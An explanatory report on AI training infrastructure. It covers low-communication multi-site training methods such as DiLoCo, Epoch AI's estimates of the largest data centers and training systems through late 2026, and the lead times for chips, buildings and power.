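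If two sites train a model with one trillion parameters and send each gradient value in 16 bits, each site sends 16 Tb (2 TB) and receives the same amount in every step. Doing this in two seconds takes 8 Tb/s in each direction, or ten channels of 800 Gb/s. A pair of fibres can carry 64 such channels, which would cut the time to 0.3 seconds. Over a 10 Gb/s internet connection, the same exchange would take 27 minutes. Adding more sites in a ring would hardly change the load, because each link would still carry about 16 Tb each way. For a mixture-of-experts model, the trillion includes inactive parameters, since training adjusts them all.

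*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000 km link and found a similar capacity. One channel carried 52 billion 16-bit values a second, so ten channels would send a trillion values in about two seconds. Much of the transfer can overlap with the backward pass, as it does within a site.

### Synchronising less often

Sites without fast links can train separately and combine their results from time to time. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

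1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is called the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser uses the average to update the starting parameters. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the previous updates.
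6. Every site receives the updated parameters and begins the next round.

With k sites, the shared update is:

average = (1/k) × sum over sites of (starting parameters − site's new parameters)

new parameters = outer optimiser(starting parameters, average)

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation and a batch eight times the normal size reached 15.30. With normal batches and eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

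In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the drop in quality changes with scale. Their sites synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training, so positive numbers are worse.

| Model size | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
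| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

By the trend in these experiments, a lab would need about 25% more compute to offset a 1.1% higher loss and about 6% more to offset a 0.3% higher loss. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the compute penalty for going from one site to eight at a factor of 1.5, relative to single-site DiLoCo. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold penalty, which is a much greater problem for a network of volunteers than for a lab with a few large sites.

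Averaging the sites' outer gradients is part of the difficulty, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats it as the method's main weakness. The gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and the average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. To correct for this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) averaged the lengths and directions separately in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, and the model improved most with 16 sites.

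Synchronising a hundredth as often reduces the link speed needed by less than a hundredfold, because in the original method sites send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. When Charles and colleagues simulated this for Llama 3's largest model, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 324 Gb/s with ordinary training and 34 Gb/s, about a tenth as much, with synchronisation every 100 steps.

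A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the exchange by sending a different part of the model at each step while training continues. In the trillion-parameter example, with six-second steps and one full exchange every 100 steps, the sites would need about 27 Gb/s instead of 8 Tb/s. Using four bits per value instead of 16 would bring this below 7 Gb/s. Using fewer than four bits is risky, because when Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried two bits, the loss rose by 32%, whereas it barely changed with four.

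Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that has broken down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, splitting the chips into eight groups kept 88% of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when it could continue without the broken parts. In tests without failures, the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2.

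*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary synchronous training. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because the synchronous run lacked the bandwidth that a lab would normally arrange.

The largest well-documented run of this kind took place outside the frontier labs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Participants synchronised every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This made each exchange 146 times smaller than sending every value at 32 bits. Each participant also kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later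 updates, to limit the harm to training. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several other tests. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the method itself reduces performance.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run as of late 2025. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants each contributed eight B200 chips, or about 160 in total. 0G, which develops a variant called DiLoCoX, says the method works at 107 billion parameters, but a parameter count does not show how long a model was trained. No public result shows how much quality a lab would lose by using DiLoCo for a frontier model.

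Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites because the copies of the model need little communication with each other. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes connected over the internet to generate attempts at training problems for its 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, generating these attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model.

### Completed runs and announced products

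Google has trained frontier models across data centers since the first Gemini. Its technical report says each group of 4,096 TPUs held a replica of the largest model, and synchronous data parallelism connected the groups within and across data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI describes Gemini 2.5 as trained across several nearby buildings and suspects there were two to four, possibly all on one campus. OpenAI has confirmed that it used multiple clusters for GPT-4.5, but this does not show how far apart they were.

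In May 2025, Nvidia tested synchronous training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. The test showed that synchronous training can work across regions, but it was not a frontier run.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 1,000 km apart. The company says the network linking its AI data centers carries up to 400 Tb/s and will support training across regions. At a tenth of that capacity, the network could send the trillion-parameter model's gradients in 0.4 seconds. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. The spending suggests Microsoft is serious about such training, but its statements about the network do not identify a model trained across both Fairwater sites.

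Oracle's Zettascale10 also connects several data centers, but within a single campus. Oracle's announcement, *Oracle Unveils Next-Gen Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Zettascale10 Cluster for AI* (AIwire, 2025), describes clusters of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs within a two-kilometre radius. Each GPU connects to several separate networks, so traffic can switch to another if one fails. Oracle and OpenAI first deployed the design in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle planned to offer it to customers in the second half of 2026. The advertised peak of 16 zettaFLOPS (1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s) works out to 20,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, four times a GB200 chip's 8-bit speed. It therefore greatly overstates the speed the system could reach in an 8-bit training run.

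Nvidia sells Spectrum-XGS, networking equipment for joining data centers, and has added support for such connections to NCCL, the software library GPUs use to exchange data. These products make multi-site training easier for other companies, but their release is not evidence that a lab has used them for a large run.

### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

The main reason to split a training run across sites is that one site may not have enough electrical power. In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether a lab could run a 10-gigawatt training system by drawing power from many places. It imagined data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. At 30% utilisation, these could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used for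 Grok 4.

Epoch AI assumed that the whole run would be synchronous pretraining, the hardest case for distant sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would process a batch of 1.1 billion tokens and take 4.8 seconds. Links of 6,000 Tb/s could exchange the gradients in about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds of delay along the fibre. Even if the exchange didn't overlap with computation at all, the run would take less than 5% longer.

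The result depends on the batch size. The formula given earlier yields a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens for this much data, a third of Epoch AI's figure. With batches of that size, each step would last only 1.5 seconds, and the same exchange could add 14% to the training time. A lab could reduce the delay with faster links or by overlapping more of the exchange with computation. The cost of the network would probably not stop a lab, since Epoch AI estimated it at $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

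Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer a single campus when it could get enough power, and to turn to distributed clusters mainly above 10 gigawatts. Long links can fail, permits for fibre across several states are complicated to obtain, and a future training method might need more communication than the links could carry.

A week later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave figures suggesting that labs could avoid training across distant sites for about two years. If past trends held, the largest training run in late 2027 would use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 5 million when completed in September 2027. Meta's Hyperion site would eventually be as large, but its first phase was not due until January 2028. A single site could therefore be enough for the largest run, provided that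 one lab could use half of it as one training system.

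## How large the clusters are, and how outsiders know

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site holds, so most public figures are estimates that outsiders make from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's database of these estimates covered 99 AI data centers at the end of November 2026. It counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and have the same hardware owner or operator. The buildings need not share a network, so an entry may not correspond to one training system.

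### Cooling equipment, permits and company statements

Almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment around a building indicates how much computing the building can run. Researchers at Epoch AI identify the type of cooling unit in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. They estimate each unit's capacity with formulas fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculate:

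IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity for servers and networking equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

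One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, for which the formulas give 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW. The method fails when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

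One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. For Amazon's largest site, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports as well as images.

Air quality permits are a second source of evidence. Developers normally need one because backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number of generators planned and the size of each. Generators often cover a site's full peak demand, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover much less. Permits also describe plans, which can change before anyone installs the equipment. Drone and thermal images help show which buildings are running.

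Occasionally a company discloses its chips. SpaceX did so in the prospectus for its stock market listing, because it had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now owns xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis. With a known chip count, the calculation runs in the other direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans and uses it to check the cooling estimates where it can use both.

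### From megawatts to H100-equivalents in Abilene

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is the first in Stargate, its data center programme with Oracle and SoftBank. It has eight buildings. Epoch AI found six estimates of the power capacity of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Going from there to H100-equivalents takes five steps:

1. Dividing 147 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power.
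2. Dividing by 1.14 leaves 92 MW for the AI servers.
3. At 2 kilowatts (kW) of server power per chip, that supports about 46,000 chips.
4. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the building holds about 116,000.
5. Eight such buildings hold about 930,000.

The figure of 2 kW per chip comes from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which gives 220 MW for 110,000 GB300 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about 9% more than this calculation, mainly because it uses a lower power per chip. Epoch AI's totals correspond to about 403,000 chips on 824 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.8 kW of server power per chip.

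Such close agreement is possible because the type of chip at Abilene is known. At most sites, researchers have to infer it from the chips the owner was buying at the time, assuming chips go into use about three months after they are sold. A wrong guess can greatly change the capacity estimate even when the power estimate is right. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the figure for Huawei's Wuhu site in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising the estimated mix of chips, while the power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

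### Errors and missing sites

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it could check the cooling method against other evidence, such as chip counts, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The researchers had tuned the method partly on these same cases, so errors at new sites could be larger.

Epoch AI gives a narrower range for the computing capacity of record-setting sites, which receive the most research. It expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, so an estimate of one million H100-equivalents means roughly 770,000 to 1.3 million. The date the capacity came into use may be off by three months.

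The database also leaves out much of the world's AI computing. At the end of March 2026 it covered 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents, about 26% of the 20.2 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that coverage had reached 46% by 3 December, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The database mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, and small sites are hard to find. These gaps affect estimates of global capacity much more than estimates of the largest single site, because the researchers looked for the biggest sites first. Any large site they missed is most likely outside the United States.

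### Record holders since GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that it had about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, which would be about 8,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, xAI opened the first Colossus with 100,000 H100s, more than any other cluster at the time, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The record then changed hands several times. Epoch AI lists these sites as the largest by computing capacity up to May 2026:

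| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

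In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to these records and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit used ten observations, nine of which appear in the published table. Several of the ten are successive stages of the same site, so they are not independent.

To test how much the errors mattered, the researchers varied the sizes and dates at random 1,000 times and refitted the curve each time. Growth ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile, a doubling every ten months, to 5.1 times at the 95th, a doubling every five. The slower rates are close to the longer-run trend in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, summarised by Human Progress, in which the performance of leading systems grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Growth appears to have sped up since 2024, but the records from that period are too few to establish it.

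Later data fit the June curve. Extended to the end of November 2026, the curve gives about 1.45 million H100-equivalents. By then Epoch AI put the largest site, Colossus 2, at 1.475 million. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2, which it expected to be the most powerful data center in 2026. Both forecasts were close, although the 1.475 million figure is also an Epoch AI estimate, not a count from inside the buildings.

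### The largest operating sites in late 2026

The first five rows use Epoch AI figures from the end of November 2026. The figures for Fairwater Wisconsin and the Google sites come from Epoch AI's June data, which include computing capacity but not power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others |
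| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | not listed | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | not listed | 310,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |
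| Google Columbus, Ohio | not listed | 220,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | not listed | 210,000 | Google | Google DeepMind |

The table's ranking is incomplete below fifth place. In June, for example, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, to reach 510,000 H100-equivalents by September. The order at the top is also uncertain. Colossus 2's error range overlaps with Abilene's, and the difference between Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is far too small to show which is larger.

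New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips, and the site works out to about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power, compared with about 1.2 for Abilene's Blackwell chips. The largest site by power may therefore not be the largest by computing capacity. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Colossus 2 was already well ahead in computing capacity, and by the end of the month it led on both measures.

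Google has no site among the top five, but it has many of moderate size. In mid-June, Epoch AI's data included 14 operating Google sites with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total. The sites in the neighbouring cities of Columbus and New Albany together had about 430,000, more than the Pryor site. Because Google trains models across data centers, its largest training system could be bigger than its largest site.

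News reports sometimes use "data center" for an even wider area. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic was using one million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier, which covers three states. That many chips would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle, part of the same project, had only 300,000 H100-equivalents.

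### Announced, installed and operating capacity

A company may announce chips long before it can run them. Early in 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW and advertised it as having 550,000 Blackwell chips. Satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had just 239 MW of IT power in January, enough for its first 110,000 GB200s, and did not pass 1 GW until November.

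In September, Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. He said three more batches of 220,000 GB300s each would follow, one that weekend, one at the end of November and one by the end of December (凤凰网, *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心*, 2026). That would bring Colossus 2 to 1.21 million chips. Adding the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 gives the 1.44 million in the headline of Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026).

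If the first two batches had arrived on schedule, Colossus 2 would have held 990,000 chips at the end of November, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents corresponds to about 584,000 chips.

Power helps explain the difference. By SpaceX's figures for power per chip, with the usual allowance for other equipment, 1.21 million chips would need about 2.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI projected in August that the site's three buildings would have 1.5 GW in early 2027. According to Morales's headline, SpaceXAI is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring the additional systems fully online. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that Musk had announced two more buildings just across the state line in Mississippi. Some of the chips in Musk's schedule may therefore have arrived before there was power to run them, or may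 be intended for buildings that did not yet exist. Epoch AI could also have missed recent installations, since the latest satellite image on its August page for the site dates from 23 June.

Forecasts by independent researchers can also be too high. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta Prometheus to reach one million H100-equivalents by October, but its figure at the end of November was 770,000. The leaders change when sites are ranked by planned power. Two of the top five, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and OpenAI's site in New Mexico, had no operating AI chips in the June data.

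Even the operating figures depend partly on judgement. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were in operation. The site's figure in its database then rose from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents on 28 October and to 1,019,000 on 1 November. Epoch AI's June data had forecast completion on 1 November. Epoch AI generates its list of changes automatically from the dataset, so the last increase may reflect a scheduled date rather than a new observation that all eight buildings were running.

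Sites also run below their operating capacity on average. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. This share differs from utilisation in the compute identity, since a chip can draw a lot of power while it waits for data.

### The layout and tenants of Colossus 2

Colossus 2 grew in stages. SpaceX's prospectus describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s and a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Epoch AI matched these stages to changes in cooling equipment and turbines:

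| Estimated date | Chips in operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | plus 110,000 GB300 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | plus 220,000 GB300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The June figure has some independent support. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and that the turbines could supply about 900 MW, both within about 10% of the chip-based estimate. At that time the site had two buildings, with a third under construction.

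SpaceX's separate descriptions of the first and second clusters do not settle whether they share a training network. A May 2026 post by Musk, reported in Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs*, is more informative. He said SpaceX was close to finishing training software that was optimised for 220,000 GB300s and would make heavy use of pipeline parallelism. The batches in his September schedule were the same size. Together, the two statements suggest that SpaceXAI builds training systems of about 220,000 GB300s. Each system would equal 556,000 H100-equivalents, or 38% of the site's estimated capacity in late November. Basenor is a shop's blog and a weak source, and neither statement rules out linking several of these systems for one run.

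SpaceXAI also rents out much of its hardware. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes an agreement that gives Anthropic the use of about 325,000 chips at the two Colossus sites until May 2029. Either party can end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The first announcement covered all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips, so about 100,000 of Anthropic's chips should be at Colossus 2. Wccftech reports that the deal covers only Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of both sites.

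According to Wccftech, Google has a deal tied mainly to Colossus 2, and Reflection is renting GB300s there for $150 million a month from July 2026 to June 2029. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, also uses the site. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for its 325,000 chips. At the same average price, Reflection would get about 39,000 chips. The actual number is probably lower, because GB300s should cost more than the older chips in Anthropic's mix.

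These tenants do not share one training run. Unless their contracts allow SpaceXAI to take chips back, its own largest run can use only well below the site's total capacity. Colossus 2 can therefore be the largest site in the world without containing the largest training system.

### The largest single training system

The largest site and the largest training system may already have been in different places in 2025. That September, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", with an exception for Google because of its skill at training across data centers. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. In Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle already ranked higher, at 300,000 H100-equivalents against about 280,000 for Colossus 1. That gap is well within the error range, so the difference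 in ranking may come from errors in the estimates as much as from what each source counted.

By late 2026, Abilene looked like a stronger candidate than Colossus 2. OpenAI is its only listed user, and its roughly 403,000 chips are well within the limit of Oracle's Zettascale10 network design, which Oracle first deployed there. About three quarters of the chips are B300s and the rest are B200s, which have less memory, so a run across the whole site would have to fit within the B200s' memory or assign them different work. Epoch AI expects Abilene to host OpenAI's largest compute cluster, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI has used all eight buildings for one run.

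New Carlisle also has a single listed user, Anthropic, but spreads its chips over many more buildings. When its capacity was 686,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI observed two newly roofed buildings, numbers 17 and 18, and bare land for another 14. Amazon and Anthropic might still connect the chips into one system, as Meta did across several buildings.

The table shows how much these distinctions matter by giving the output of four systems over 100 days at 8-bit precision and 30% utilisation.

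| Training system | H100-equivalents | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, as in the first Colossus | 100,000 | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 220,000 GB300s, as in Musk's description | 556,000 | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| All of Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

Treating all of Colossus 2 as one system gives 2.7 times as much training compute as counting only a single group of 220,000 GB300s. That gap is larger than the usual error in estimating a site's capacity, so better satellite images would not show how large a run the site can support. An outsider would also need to know how the buildings are networked and which chips SpaceXAI has kept for itself.

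## How long new chips, buildings and power take to arrive

A lab that has outgrown its largest training system needs more chips, a building to hold them and electricity to run them. The lead time is the period from the decision to obtain this capacity to its first use in training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it grows with the size of the project:

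| What the lab needs | Typical spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

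A lab can rent up to a few thousand GPUs at short notice, enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as much compute, so frontier runs depend on slower ways of getting hardware.

### The stages and how they overlap

Developers can work on the building, the power supply and the chips at the same time. Only installation and testing have to wait for all three:

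lead time ≈ longest of (power, construction, chip delivery) + installation and testing

Suppose power takes 24 months, construction 16 and chip delivery 6, all in parallel, followed by 3 months of installation. The lead time is 27 months, and faster chip delivery would not shorten it. The lab could wait 18 months before ordering the chips without delaying the cluster, which might let it buy a newer generation.

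Actual durations vary widely between projects:

| Stage | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for an on-site power plant | Six days at Abilene, possibly years elsewhere | Site preparation, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | Construction, chip production |
| Transformer delivery | 2–3 years | Construction, chip production |
| Delivery of large gas turbines | 5–7 years | Construction, chip production |
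| Land clearing to first working building | 16 months at Abilene | Power supply, chip production |
| Chip order to delivery | About 6 months | Power supply, construction |
| Chip installation | Weeks to 3 months | Construction of later buildings |

The transformer figure and the lower turbine figure come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The permit and grid figures and the higher turbine figure come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy projects. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites the installation times reported by the cloud company CoreWeave, which were about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year.

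Testing can be quick. Nvidia reported that xAI began training on the first Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived. But a new site may stay unreliable for some time. The Information, cited by Cleanview, reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

### Making the chips

Factories build accelerators layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens of processors. This takes roughly three to five months for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, including Nvidia's.

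The next step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor beside its memory on a base with very fine wiring, so that data can move between them much faster than it could across an ordinary circuit board. The memory is high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. Finally, server makers assemble the packaged chips into racks with power supplies, cooling and network links.

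A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished accelerators. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Memory is short partly because each GB300 needs 3.5 times as much of it as an H100.

Chip manufacturers cannot expand quickly. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines for advanced chip factories, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Epoch AI estimates that the whole process takes about two years, including installing the machines and learning to produce few faulty chips. Manufacturers are also wary of building too much. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, they will probably expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

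The time between a chip's announcement and its use in a large cluster is longer than its production time. This table uses 100,000 chips as the threshold for a large cluster:

| Chip | Nvidia's announcement | First cluster of about 100,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 29 months |
| Blackwell (GB200) | March 2024 | Colossus 2, October 2025 | 19 months |

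The cluster dates are estimates by Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site opened in the same month as Colossus 2 and was probably large enough to count too. Blackwell reached this scale faster than Hopper, even though Nvidia had to revise part of the Blackwell design in 2024 to reduce the number of faulty chips. But the gap also depends on demand and available sites. In 2022, no lab was ready to fill a building with 100,000 H100s, whereas by 2024 several companies were building sites for Blackwell.

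Nvidia first presented specifications for Rubin in March 2025 and launched it in January 2026. A 19-month gap would put the first comparable Rubin cluster between October 2026 and August 2027, depending on which date counts as the announcement. Musk's schedule for Colossus 2 still listed only Blackwell chips through December 2026.

Announced orders are a poor guide to how many chips are running. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 100,128 GB200 and GB300 chips in use on 1 July 2026, another 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million in announced projects. Those figures put just under 5% of the total in use, which is much too low because the index lists Colossus 2 as still installing about 110,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that 440,000 were already running there in June. Correcting that entry raises the share to more than a fifth.

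### Getting enough power

GPT-4 reportedly trained on 30 MW, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, which an ordinary large data center could supply. A single building at Abilene has more than three times as much IT power, and the whole site has 27 times as much. Sites on this scale usually need new substations and transmission lines, or their own power plants.

In many places, getting a grid connection now takes longer than construction. Cleanview reports that the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped accepting requests. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That total also includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so it is a poor measure of demand from data centers.

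Developers in the United States have responded by planning their own gas-fired power plants. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation, puts these projects at 47 GW. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. A site with its own plant also needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to run reliably as its demand swings, and turbines are scarce. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centers in general.

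xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI would expect a project of that size to take about two years. xAI saved time by moving into a former factory in Memphis and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. The 122 days probably leave out part of the wait for chips, since H100 deliveries were taking tens of weeks.

SpaceXAI used the same approach at Colossus 2 on a much larger scale. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that a plant across the state line in Mississippi has a permit for 41 turbines with a combined output of 1.2 GW. The local utility had been supplying less than 160 MW in total to the two Colossus sites. In August 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the regional grid, approved a request for more than 100 MW. Musk wrote on 29 November that a new high-voltage connection would add almost 1 GW, but he gave no date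 and TVA had not confirmed it. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 1,246 MW of IT power, which would mean a peak demand of 1.5 to 1.7 GW once cooling and other losses are included. The new connection may therefore be necessary even for the chips already there.

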